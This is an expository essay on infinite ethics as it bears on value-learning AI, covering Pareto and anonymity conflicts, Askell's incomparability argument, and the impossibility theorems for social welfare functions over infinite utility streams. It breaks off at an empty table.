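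| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Dense | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

1. Persons 3, 7, 11 and so on are better off in Dense, and nobody is worse off. By strong Pareto, Dense is better.
2. Starting from Sparse, give person 5's good life to person 3, person 9's to person 5, person 13's to person 7, and so on. Give the neutral lives, in order, to the even-numbered people. The result is Dense.
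3. By full anonymity, this reshuffling leaves the value unchanged, so Sparse and Dense are equally good. This contradicts step 1.

Finite anonymity would not justify step 3, because the reshuffling moves infinitely many lives. Van Liedekerke's own streams, which Askell reports in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. They differ at only one location, so one extra good life is enough to produce the contradiction.

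The mathematician Joel David Hamkins and the philosopher Barbara Montero found another example. Suppose there is a person for every integer, including the negative ones, and person i has welfare i. Now everyone gains 1. Person i's new level, i + 1, is the level that person i + 1 had before, so the two worlds contain the same welfare levels and differ only in who has which. Strong Pareto implies that the world has improved, but full anonymity implies that it is only as good as before. The same conflict arises if everyone gains or loses a million.

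This example needs welfare levels with no upper or lower limit, whereas Van Liedekerke's needs only two levels. But this example relies on a weaker form of Pareto, which applies only when everyone gains. Someone who gives up strong Pareto but keeps this weaker form therefore still faces a contradiction.

### The case against full anonymity

Most theorists keep Pareto and give up full anonymity. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng calls principles like Pareto "so compelling" that people will prefer to reject whatever conflicts with them. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne regards Pareto as a core commitment of utilitarianism that captures its spirit better than adding up totals does. Askell argues that if everybody would be better off in one world than in another, everybody has a reason to prefer the first, and it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone could object.

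Defenders of Pareto also deny that dropping full anonymity means favouring some people over others. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) consider a ranking that places one world above another only when strong Pareto requires it. This ranking favours no one, yet it violates full anonymity because it places Dense above Sparse. It satisfies permutation invariance, which Goodman and Lederman therefore think expresses impartiality better.

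Askell traces the appeal of full anonymity to a confusion about relations. Two houses can be exactly alike even if one is next door to a school and the other is miles away, because being next door is a relation between two buildings and can't be determined from a description of the house alone. Askell thinks "at least as good as" works similarly. Whether Dense is better than Sparse depends partly on the fact that the same people live in both, which a list of the welfare levels in each world leaves out.

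Someone who gives up full anonymity can keep finite anonymity, which never conflicts with strong Pareto. But finite anonymity is a weak guarantee of fairness. The mathematical economist Luc Lauwers describes a contrived rule that values a stream by the limit of its even-numbered entries. The rule ignores half the population, so it gives 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 5, 1, 5, 1, … the same value. It still satisfies finite anonymity, because finitely many swaps never affect a limit.

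Lauwers proposes a stronger principle, "fixed-step anonymity", under which a stream stays equally good if we divide it into blocks of some fixed length and reshuffle it within those blocks. This is compatible with strong Pareto, and it makes x = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, … equally good, since swapping the two places in each block of two turns x into y. Its weakness is that it depends on the order of the list, and people, unlike times, have no natural order that could justify the blocks. If we renumber the same people so that two of those with good lives in x come before each one with a good life in y, the streams become 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … and 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …, and no reshuffling within blocks of a fixed length turns one into the other.

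### The case against Pareto

Hamkins and Montero keep full anonymity's central idea, that a world is exactly as good as a perfect copy of it. They accept that raising people's welfare never makes a world worse, but deny that it always makes the world better. In one of their examples, which Askell quotes, a soccer team has a player for every integer, and each player's talent equals the number on his shirt. Training then raises everybody's talent by 1. The players can pass their shirts along so that every number matches its wearer's talent again, without the team ordering any new ones. Hamkins and Montero argue that a team that had improved would need new shirts.

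In their other example, Dan and Daniela each spend an eternity travelling from hell to heaven. Both lives have daily welfare levels of …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, but Dan is one day ahead, so he is better off on every date. Hamkins and Montero think nobody has a reason to prefer Dan's life to Daniela's, because the two lives contain the same days in the same order.

Askell answers that strong Pareto over people doesn't rank Dan's life above Daniela's. Only a version that treats dates as the locations does, so the example counts against using dates as locations. The soccer team is harder to dismiss because its locations are people. Askell replies that a player who cared about talent would want to be on the trained team, whichever player he was. That seems right if the question is what each player has reason to want. But Hamkins and Montero are asking how good the team is, and they could say that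 nothing about the team as a whole has changed.

Van Liedekerke and Lauwers object to Pareto on different grounds. They would require us to rank an infinite world as better only when a sufficiently large infinite group gains. Strong Pareto, they write, demands that in an infinite crowd "we still see the face of every single person", which they consider excessive. They also fear that strong Pareto, combined with some other principles they find plausible, makes discounting unavoidable. Askell replies that their weaker requirement permits indifference to very large gains for any finite number of people. This would be a serious defect in an AI, which would again have no reason to distribute the vaccine that saves a million lives.

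The strongest argument against Pareto may come from a third world, whose inhabitants exist in neither Sparse nor Dense. Every second one of them has a good life. This world looks exactly as good as Dense, since it differs only in who the people are. But it also looks exactly as good as Sparse, since we can pair its inhabitants with those of Sparse, good life with good life and neutral with neutral. If both judgments were correct, Sparse and Dense would be equally good, contrary to Pareto. A defender of Pareto has to reject at least one of these judgments, and any choice between them would be arbitrary. The natural response is that the third world is incomparable with both Sparse and Dense.

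### Askell's argument for widespread incomparability

Askell shows that this way out is unavoidable for anyone who accepts strong Pareto and three further premises, and that the incomparability spreads to a vast number of other pairs. The four premises are:

1. Strong Pareto over people.
2. Transitivity: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
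3. Qualitativeness: if two pairs of worlds are alike in every respect except which particular people play which roles, the same ranking holds in both pairs.
4. The Permutation Principle: for any pair of worlds, and any way of reassigning the roles among people, there is another pair that is exactly like it with the roles reassigned.

Her main example involves two archipelagos, Clement and Stormy, each with infinitely many islands and four inhabitants per island. In Clement the weather is good, and three people on every island are happy and one is miserable, while in Stormy three are miserable and one is happy. The two share no inhabitants. Clement seems obviously better, and Askell notes that many people would consider it wrong to bring about Stormy instead.

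We can show why the premises prevent this ranking by dividing the people into six infinite groups. Group A contains everyone who is happy in Clement, and groups B and C together contain everyone who is miserable there. Groups D and E together contain everyone who is happy in Stormy, and group F contains everyone who is miserable there. We then have each member of A trade roles with a member of D, each member of B with a member of E, and each member of C with a member of F.

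| World | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | happy | miserable | miserable | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | happy | happy | miserable |
| Swapped Clement | – | – | – | happy | miserable | miserable |
| Swapped Stormy | happy | happy | miserable | – | – | – |

The Permutation Principle provides the two swapped worlds. Now suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy.

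- Stormy is better than Swapped Clement by strong Pareto, because the same people live in both, group E is better off in Stormy and nobody is worse off.
- Swapped Clement is at least as good as Swapped Stormy by qualitativeness, because this pair is just like the original pair.
- Swapped Stormy is better than Clement by strong Pareto, because group B is better off and nobody is worse off.

By transitivity, Clement would be better than itself, which is impossible. So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy. If we instead split the happy people in Clement and the miserable people in Stormy, a similar argument shows that Stormy is not at least as good as Clement, so the two worlds are incomparable.

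The three-to-one ratio plays no part in the proof. The argument would work equally well if Clement had a thousand happy people for every miserable one, because all it needs is infinitely many people of both kinds in both worlds. Askell extends the result to many other pairs. For example, two worlds with different populations are incomparable if each has infinitely many people at some lowest level and infinitely many at some highest level, the levels are the same in both worlds, and nobody falls outside that range. (The populations must also be countable, meaning that we can number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on.)

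Anyone who wants to rank Clement above Stormy has to reject a premise. Without transitivity, the ranking could run in a circle. Without qualitativeness, the value of a world could depend on whether its president is Barack Obama or somebody exactly like him. That seems unfair, and Askell adds that it suggests no sensible way of ranking worlds.

The Permutation Principle is the most technical premise and perhaps the easiest to doubt. Some philosophers think that a person could not have had different parents, in which case Bill Clinton and his father could not trade roles. Askell replies that rankings can hold even between impossible worlds. Suppose John is the only person in two worlds, happy in one and miserable in the other. If we learned that he has different parents in the miserable world, we would still judge the happy world better. This reply is fairly convincing. Even if it fails, the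 argument only needs people in the archipelagos to trade islands and degrees of happiness, which hardly anyone regards as essential to who a person is.

Askell would rather accept that some outcomes are incomparable than give up strong Pareto. This creates a practical problem, since an agent that cannot rank its options may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

### How much permutation invariance allows

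Goodman and Lederman sharpen the result by using a single fixed population. They no longer need assumptions about people trading parents or other roles, only that every pattern of good and neutral lives is possible. They credit Askell with the theorem that strong Pareto and permutation invariance together rule out any complete ranking. The streams x and y are enough to prove this theorem.

1. Suppose x is better than y. Swap persons 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, in both streams. This turns x into y and y into x, so by permutation invariance y is better than x, a contradiction. The supposition that y is better fails in the same way.
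2. Suppose instead that they are equally good. Let z be x without person 1's good life, so z = 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. By strong Pareto, x is better than z, so y is better than z too.
3. Now leave person 1 alone and swap persons 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. This turns y into z and z into y, so by permutation invariance z is better than y, which contradicts step 2.

So x and y are incomparable. For an AI that learns the two principles from people, this settles a question that finite outcomes leave open. It also shows that permutation invariance is much stronger than finite anonymity. There are complete rankings that satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity, although nobody can write one down explicitly, and none of these rankings satisfies permutation invariance.

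Goodman and Lederman ask how many comparisons the principles allow, since the theorem might suggest that they leave almost everything unranked. They answer with a rule for comparing two worlds, w and v, in which we subtract each person's welfare in v from that person's welfare in w and add up the differences. World w is at least as good as v if, whatever order we add in, the sum either comes to zero or more or grows to infinity. If the outcome depends on the order, the worlds are incomparable.

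Goodman and Lederman prove that when there are only two levels of welfare, this is the largest ranking compatible with the two principles, meaning that no ranking that satisfies them can compare two worlds that this one leaves incomparable. With more levels, they also need to assume Quasi-Independence. Under this assumption, if w is at least as good as v, it remains so after we average each person's welfare in each world with their welfare in some third world, using the same weights throughout.

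When each world contains only finitely many different welfare levels, the rule leaves two worlds incomparable exactly when infinitely many people are better off in the first and infinitely many others are better off in the second. Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2020) gives the example of rescuing either one person or five others in a world that also contains infinitely many people whom the choice doesn't affect. Saving the five instead of the one makes five people better off by 1 and one person worse off by 1. These differences add up to 4 in any order, so saving the five is better.

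Some of the incomparable cases are surprising. Suppose everyone is at level 5, and the AI can raise infinitely many people to 7 while everyone else, also infinitely many people, falls to 4. The gains are twice as large as the losses, but the principles don't allow the AI to call this an improvement. Divide everyone into four infinite groups and consider four versions of the change, each raising a different group to 7 while the other three fall to 4. By permutation invariance, if any version is at least as good as leaving everyone at 5, all of them are. By Quasi-Independence and transitivity, so is their average. But in the average everyone is at (7 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4.75, which is worse for every person than staying at 5.

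The change is also neither worse than leaving things alone nor equally good. Suppose there are two versions of it, in which different groups fall to 4 and everyone else rises to 7. Averaging the two versions leaves nobody below 5.5. With more groups, the same reasoning covers any ratio of gains to losses, even if each gain is a saved life and each loss is a paper cut.

Some people will respond by rejecting one of the assumptions. Quasi-Independence is the most open to challenge, because it excludes concern for equality. Suppose (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good. Averaging each with (0, 2) gives (1, 1) and (0, 2), which Quasi-Independence implies are also equally good, although an egalitarian would prefer (1, 1). But the result about x and y holds even without Quasi-Independence, because its proof never uses that assumption.

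An AI could instead reject permutation invariance, as overtaking implicitly does. In another of Askell's examples, a house has one occupant at a time, forever. If the house is a mansion, two happy occupants are followed by a miserable one, and the pattern repeats. If it is a shack, two miserable occupants are followed by a happy one, and that pattern repeats. The shack's occupants are all different people from the mansion's. Overtaking favours the mansion because its running total soon moves ahead and stays ahead. But if we ignore the order of the occupants, the mansion and the shack differ no more than Clement and Stormy do, and Askell's premises make them incomparable.

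*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* describes the same tension from the standpoint of a benevolent person. It concludes that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others.

### People or times

So far we have assumed that people are the locations. For finite outcomes, it makes no difference whether we choose people or times. In an example of Askell's, five people each enjoy 10 units of welfare a year for 50 years. The total is 2,500 units whether we add up 50 units for each of the 50 years or 500 units for each of the five people.

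The philosopher James Cain showed in 1995 that infinite worlds are different. His example is a sphere of suffering that grows by a foot a year in a universe full of immortal people, who are happy until it reaches them and miserable forever after. In a simpler version, the people are in a line, and person 1 becomes miserable on day 1, person 2 on day 2, and so on.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | … |
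|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | … |
| Person 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | … |
| Person 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | … |
| Person 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

In the zone of suffering, each row is a life with at most finitely many happy days and then endless misery. Each column is a day on which finitely many people are miserable and infinitely many are happy. A zone of happiness reverses all the signs, so everyone starts out miserable and becomes happy forever. Every person has a better life in the zone of happiness, but every day goes better in the zone of suffering. Pareto over people and Pareto over times therefore give opposite rankings.

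The conflict also arises when each life and each year contains a finite amount of welfare, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Alice lives in a room until she dies, then Bob moves in, then Cindy, and so on forever. They could each live for 100 years at 10 units of welfare a year, for a total of 1,000, or for 1,000 years at 9 units a year, for a total of 9,000. The long lives are better for every occupant, but the short lives are better in every year, because whoever is in the room has 10 units instead of 9. An AI therefore can't accept Pareto for both people and times, and has to choose between them.

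Judgments about finite cases provide little guidance, because the two ways of adding up agree in those cases. Participants in the survey by Caviola and colleagues likewise gave nearly the same answer about happy people as about happy time within a life.

People's reactions to the infinite examples are more informative, and they seem to favour comparing outcomes person by person rather than time by time. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Askell quotes, would rank an outcome higher if the same people were all better off in it, regardless of how the places and times compared. Arntzenius, who defends a rule based on regions of space and time, expects most readers to put people first when the two conflict, on the grounds that ethics is about those who can be well or badly off. He has no strong view himself and would prefer to call such cases indeterminate. Bostrom supports his comparison of 2,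 2, 2, … with 1, 1, 1, … partly by noting which life most people would rather live. The same test favours the zone of happiness, since someone who had to live in one of Cain's worlds, without knowing which person they would be, would do better there. But these are the reactions of a few philosophers to examples they know well, and the test may be biased, because asking which life someone would want already assumes that lives are what matter.

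Derek Parfit's work on personal identity suggests that the locations of value are experiences, rather than people or times. He argued that if a person is only a series of connected physical and mental events, then it matters less who has an experience and more what the experience is like. He compared people to nations. When we can relieve more suffering in one country than in another, few of us think it matters which has suffered more in the past. Both of Cain's worlds contain infinitely many happy person-days and infinitely many miserable ones, so someone who added full anonymity over experiences would have to call the two worlds equally good. Askell objects that such a view can rank almost no infinite worlds.

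Wilkinson accepts that using regions of space and time gives counterintuitive results in cases like Cain's, but still prefers it because of more ordinary cases. Many acts change who is later born, so their outcomes contain different people. Pareto over people then doesn't apply directly, and arguments like Askell's imply that many such outcomes are incomparable. Positions in space and time avoid this problem because any two outcomes that an agent can choose between share the same past, so "one metre in front of me, one second from now" picks out the same position in both.

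An AI that relied on people's reactions to the room would probably choose the longer lives and conclude that people are the unit of value. But those people might reconsider their answer after learning that, together with Askell's other premises, it leaves Clement and Stormy unranked.

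## Why no formula ranks every infinite stream

Many value-learning systems, like the AI at the hospital, learn a utility function that gives every outcome one real number, so they never treat two outcomes as incomparable. Strong Pareto and permutation invariance make some infinite streams incomparable, so such an AI cannot satisfy both. But permutation invariance is demanding, and the designers might settle for strong Pareto and finite anonymity, which some complete rankings satisfy. They would then need a social welfare function, a rule that gives every utility stream one real number, higher for better streams. In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no social welfare function satisfies these two principles, even if every life is worth either 0 or 1.

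### From Diamond to Basu and Mitra

The economist Peter Diamond had proved a narrower result in 1965: if welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and even the weaker kind of continuity. Under that kind, two streams count as close only if they are close at every location at once.

Basu and Mitra's theorem also rules out the discontinuous utility functions that Diamond's theorem allows, because it doesn't assume continuity. Their proof lists all the fractions between 0 and 1, then builds a stream for every real number r in that range. The stream has a good life (1) at each place where the listed fraction is below r, and a neutral life (0) everywhere else.

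| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | … |
| Stream for 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Stream for 0.3, plus one good life | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Stream for 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

Suppose a social welfare function W satisfies both principles.

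1. Change the first 0 in the stream for r to a 1. By strong Pareto, W gives the improved stream a higher value. The two values mark the ends of a gap on the number line, which we can call the gap for r.
2. Now take a larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so the stream for s has all the good lives in the stream for r and infinitely many more.
3. The improved stream for r has only one extra good life. If the stream for s has a good life at the same place, it is better than the improved stream by strong Pareto. If not, swap the extra good life into a place whose fraction lies between r and s. Finite anonymity implies that the swap doesn't change the value, and strong Pareto then makes the stream for s better.
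4. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, and no two gaps overlap.
5. Every gap contains a rational number (a fraction or whole number, positive or negative), and separate gaps contain different ones. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so there aren't enough to go round. This is a contradiction.

In the table, moving the extra good life from place 1 to place 2 makes the improved stream for 0.3 match the stream for 0.4 through place 18. The stream for 0.4 moves ahead at place 19, where the fraction is 3/8.

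Familiar formulas avoid the contradiction by violating one of the two principles. If we weight the places by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the good life at place 1 counts so heavily that the improved stream for 0.3 scores higher than the stream for 0.4. The gaps can overlap like this because the formula violates finite anonymity. A long-run average treats everyone alike, but it violates strong Pareto because one more good life doesn't change it, so its gaps have no width.

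Diamond's theorem follows from Basu and Mitra's. Under Diamond's three conditions, any stream is at least as good as 0, 0, 0, … and at most as good as 1, 1, 1, …. If we raise the level of a constant stream smoothly from 0 to 1, continuity guarantees that at some level it is exactly as good as the original stream. We could use that level as the original stream's score, and the scores would form a social welfare function of the kind that Basu and Mitra's theorem rules out.

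The result also applies to an AI that chooses between gambles. An AI that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions acts as if it had a utility function, which gives a number to every guaranteed outcome too. If its outcomes include all streams of 0s and 1s, it must violate strong Pareto or finite anonymity in at least one comparison, however its designers trained it.

### Complete rankings without numbers

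We can rank things without assigning them numbers. Suppose we rank pairs of real numbers by their first entry and use the second only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. Anyone can apply this rule, but no real-valued function can represent it. Each possible first entry would need its own gap, such as the one between the values of (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 1), and there are again too many gaps to fit on the real line.

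An AI might instead use a complete ranking of streams that doesn't come from assigning each stream a number. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) sketches the argument. It starts with a partial ranking that places one stream above another only if we can reshuffle finitely many of the first stream's entries so that it is better somewhere and worse nowhere. This leaves many pairs unranked, including x = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 then guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with the partial one on every pair the partial one ranks.

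With finitely many streams, we could build the complete ranking by picking an unranked pair, deciding it either way, adding whatever transitivity requires, and repeating. There are too many infinite streams to go through like this, so Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice. By this axiom, there is a way to select one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if nobody can state a rule for selecting them.

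*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) describes another construction, in which the arbitrary choices are easier to see. It compares running totals and uses a free ultrafilter to settle the cases that overtaking leaves open. The ultrafilter specifies which sets of steps are decisive. For any set of steps, either that set or the set of all remaining steps is decisive, but not both. These specifications must be consistent with one another, and no finite set can be decisive. The running total of x is ahead of that of y at odd steps and equal to it at even ones, so x is better if the odd steps are decisive, and the two are equally good if the even steps are. Defining the ultrafilter requires a choice like this for every way of dividing the steps into two sets. If the set of multiples of each whole number is decisive, the ranking also satisfies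 fixed-step anonymity, and x and y are equally good. But the existence of a free ultrafilter also depends on a form of the axiom of choice.

### Why nobody can write one down

In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that proving the existence of a complete ranking with strong Pareto and finite anonymity requires the axiom of choice or something like it. Zame and Lauwers confirmed this with different proofs. Both show that the standard axioms of set theory are not enough, even with the axiom of dependent choice, a weaker principle that permits an endless series of choices made one after another. Zame notes that these axioms are enough for almost all of formal economics and all of classical analysis.

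Lauwers's proof turns any such ranking into a strange colouring of the infinite sets of whole numbers. Cut the line of people into blocks, with a new block starting at each number in the set. Let the stream Odd give good lives to everyone in blocks 1, 3, 5 and so on, and let Even give them to everyone in blocks 2, 4, 6 and so on. Colour the set red if Even is better than Odd, and blue otherwise. For the set of all whole numbers, each block is one person, so Odd is x and Even is y. Whatever the ranking makes of x and y, we can change the colour by removing numbers from the set:

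- If y is better than x, the set is red. Remove 1. Odd is now y, and Even is x without person 1's good life, so Odd is better and the remaining set is blue.
- If x is better than y, the set is blue. Remove 1, 4 and 5. Even now gives good lives to persons 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, …, which is x with person 1's good life moved to person 4. Odd gives them to persons 2, 6, 8, 10, …, which is y without person 4's good life. Even is better, so the remaining set is red.
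- If x and y are equally good, the set is blue. Remove 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on. Odd now gives good lives to three people in every four and Even to one in four, so Odd is strictly better. We can then turn the set red by the same method as in the previous case.

Similar removals work from any starting set, so every infinite set contains infinite subsets of both colours. Mathematicians call such a colouring a non-Ramsey set. Adrian Mathias proved in 1977 that the standard axioms plus dependent choice cannot establish that a non-Ramsey set exists. Frank Ramsey showed in 1928 that if we colour pairs of numbers instead, some infinite set always has all its pairs in one colour. That year he also published the best-known attack on discounting the welfare of later generations, a practice he called "ethically indefensible". Lauwers points out a tension between the two works.

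Zame's proof uses probability. Suppose we draw two streams at random, with every welfare level equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under any complete ranking with the two principles, the set of pairs in which the first stream is at least as good as the second is non-measurable, so that event has no probability. In 1970 Robert Solovay described a model of set theory in which dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers is measurable, so no such ranking exists in that model. Solovay's construction needs an extra assumption about very large infinities. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, note that a 2023 proof by Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi avoids this assumption.

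Greinecker and Nielsen also refute Zame's claim that any strict ranking unaffected by finite swaps must leave almost all pairs of streams with neither ranked strictly above the other. Their counterexample is a version of Svensson's ranking that adds no unnecessary ties and therefore ranks one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame's remaining theorems still hold, because the faulty step is valid when the sets involved are measurable.

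For the same reason, the original claim still holds for explicit rules such as overtaking. Nobody can write down a ranking that decides almost every pair. If we fill in two streams by tossing coins, the difference between their running totals behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. With probability 1 it changes sign infinitely often, so neither stream stays ahead and overtaking leaves them incomparable.

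### What a program can do instead

There is a simpler reason why no program that reads two streams one location at a time can rank every pair and satisfy strong Pareto. Given two copies of 0, 0, 0, …, such a program must eventually answer that they are equally good, perhaps after reading 1,000 entries of each. If we then change entry 1,001 of one copy to a 1, the program reads the same entries and gives the same answer, although the changed copy is better under strong Pareto.

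We could let the program revise its answer forever and count only the answer it settles on. This helps with strong Pareto, because the program would eventually find the extra 1. But every ranking that a program can define this way is measurable, so Zame's theorem implies that no complete ranking of this kind satisfies both principles.

The theorems don't rule out an explicit partial ranking. Examples include Svensson's starting point, overtaking, and Goodman and Lederman's rule of adding up the differences in any order. A program based on such a rule must be able to report that two streams are incomparable, as well as that one is better than, worse than or equal to the other. For overtaking, at least, its designers can't fill in the missing verdicts by giving each stream a number, because Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*,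 prove that no social welfare function preserves the overtaking criterion.

The difference between scoring and comparing matters even for an AI that only wants to respect gains to finitely many people, such as the million people saved by the vaccine. If it compares two options directly, it can add up the differences between them. To score each option separately, it could sort all streams into families, with two streams in the same family if they differ at only finitely many locations. It would then pick one stream in each family as a baseline and score the others by how much more or less welfare they have than that baseline. These scores satisfy finite anonymity and go up whenever one person gains.

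There is no known rule for picking the baselines, and a better scoring method wouldn't avoid the problem. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) shows that even with only two welfare levels, every social welfare function with these two properties is non-constructive. An AI can therefore follow an explicit rule if it compares options in pairs, but not if it scores them one at a time.

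Dubey and Laguzzi's main results concern a different principle, Strong Equity. It applies when a choice affects only two people and the same one is worse off either way, and it favours the outcome that is better for that person. A social welfare function satisfying Strong Equity exists exactly when the possible welfare levels are countable. With seven levels, they can write one down. With eight or more, any such function is non-constructive, meaning that it can be proved to exist but not stated explicitly. Even the explicit function would be a poor guide for an AI, because it gives higher scores to welfare levels nearer the middle of the scale. Raising everyone from the middle level to the highest would lower the score.

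### Weaker forms of Pareto

Designers who insist on a real-valued function could keep finite anonymity and weaken Pareto. Under each version of Pareto in the table, an outcome counts as better if nobody loses and a certain group gains.

| Who has to gain | Sets of welfare levels that allow a social welfare function |
|---|---|
| At least one person (strong Pareto) | None with two or more levels |
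| Infinitely many people | None with two or more levels |
| A group whose share of the first n people keeps returning above some positive level as n grows | None with two or more levels |
| A group whose share of the first n people eventually stays above some positive level | Finite sets only |
| Everyone except finitely many people (almost weak Pareto) | Sets that contain no copy of the ordered integers |
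| Everyone (weak Pareto) | Sets that contain no copy of the ordered integers |

Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, proved the result about returning shares by adapting Basu and Mitra's argument. They replace each place in the list of fractions with a block of people, and block n ends at person n! (1 × 2 × … × n). The blocks grow so fast that block 10 contains 90% of everyone up to its end, and block 100 contains 99%. When infinitely many blocks improve, the share of people who gain therefore rises close to 100% again and again, and the gaps reappear.

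The entry for almost weak Pareto comes from Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. A set of levels contains a copy of the ordered integers if some of its members form a rising sequence with no lowest or highest member. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … contain no such sequence, because every collection of them has a lowest member. The fractions between 0 and 1 contain one: …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. Any continuous scale of welfare, however narrow, also contains one and so fails the test, while the scale from −100 to +100 passes if people answer in whole points.

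Hamkins and Montero's example, with a person at every integer level, helps explain why the integers matter, since full anonymity and weak Pareto contradict each other there. Finite anonymity avoids the contradiction, but Dubey showed in 2011 that when the levels contain a copy of the integers, every complete ranking with finite anonymity and weak Pareto is non-constructive. With almost weak Pareto, likewise, either someone can state a social welfare function explicitly or every complete ranking that satisfies the principles is non-constructive.

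Dubey and Laguzzi's rule for whole-number welfare is easy to apply. The stream with fewer people at level 1 is better. If both streams have the same finite number, the comparison moves to level 2, then level 3, and so on. If it reaches a level where both streams have infinitely many people, they count as equally good.

To turn this into a number, the rule uses a list of benchmarks, each with finitely many finite counts followed by infinities. There are only countably many benchmarks, and whenever one stream beats another, some benchmark separates them. A stream's score is the sum of 1/2 if it does at least as well as benchmark 1, 1/4 if it does at least as well as benchmark 2, 1/8 for benchmark 3, and so on.

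The rule even satisfies full anonymity, since it depends only on how many people are at each level. It also satisfies stationarity, meaning that if two streams start with the same entry, removing that entry from both doesn't change their ranking. An earlier function by Dubey and Mitra, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest welfare levels in a stream (or of the limits they approach), isn't stationary. With equal weights, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … and 1/2, 3/4, 4/5, … both score 3/4. Once the shared first generation has passed, they score 5/6 and 7/8. An AI using that function might be indifferent between two plans today and prefer one of them tomorrow, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

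But the rule for whole numbers has serious drawbacks. It ranks 1, 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1000, 1000, …, because the first stream has one person at level 1 and the second has two. So a small loss to one person outweighs enormous gains to infinitely many others. The rule also treats 1, 9, 1, 9, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … as equally good, because both have infinitely many people at level 1. In a world with infinitely many people at the lowest level, an AI following this rule would again have no reason to distribute the vaccine.

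### Streams with finite descriptions

Computers can work only with finite descriptions of infinite streams, such as "every second person has a good life" or a program that prints the welfare levels one by one. A stream is called computable if a program can generate it in this way. We can list all programs by length and then alphabetically, so there are only countably many computable streams. Perhaps the theorems are about streams that no AI will ever have to consider.

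Basu and Mitra's proof fails for computable streams, because countably many gaps fit on the number line. Any countable ordering fits inside the rational numbers, so every complete ranking of the computable streams has a social welfare function. The results about non-constructiveness no longer apply either. We can start with Svensson's partial ranking, go through the unranked pairs in the order of the list, and favour the stream whose program comes earlier unless earlier decisions have already settled the pair. This ranking is arbitrary, but it is complete and explicit, and it doesn't require the axiom of choice.

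No program can calculate a value for every computable stream, even roughly, if the values satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity. For any program P, take the stream with a 1 at location n if P stops at step n, and a 0 otherwise. This stream is computable, since we can run P one step at a time. If P never stops, the stream is 0, 0, 0, …. If P stops, the stream contains a single 1, so by finite anonymity it is exactly as good as 1, 0, 0, 0, …. By strong Pareto, that stream is worth more than 0, 0, 0, …, and the difference is the same for every P. A program that calculated even rough values could therefore be used to determine whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. A discounted sum avoids the problem by violating finite anonymity. It gives almost no value to a 1 that comes very late, so we can't tell from a rough value whether the 1 is there.

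A formula does exist for streams that eventually repeat the same block forever. It uses two numbers, which a program can calculate for each stream. The first, a, is the average welfare per location in the repeating block. The second, b, is the long-run average of the running total's excess over a × n after n locations. For x, a is 1/2 and the excess alternates between 1/2 and 0, so b is 1/4. For y, a is also 1/2, but the excess alternates between −1/2 and 0, so b is −1/4. The formula ranks streams by a and breaks ties by b, so x is better than y by one half, as it was under the limit of discounted sums. This ranking satisfies strong Pareto because gains to infinitely many people raise a, and gains to finitely many raise b without changing a. It satisfies finite anonymity because a finite number of swaps changes neither number.

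| Streams to rank | Complete rankings with strong Pareto and finite anonymity | Can a program calculate one? |
|---|---|---|
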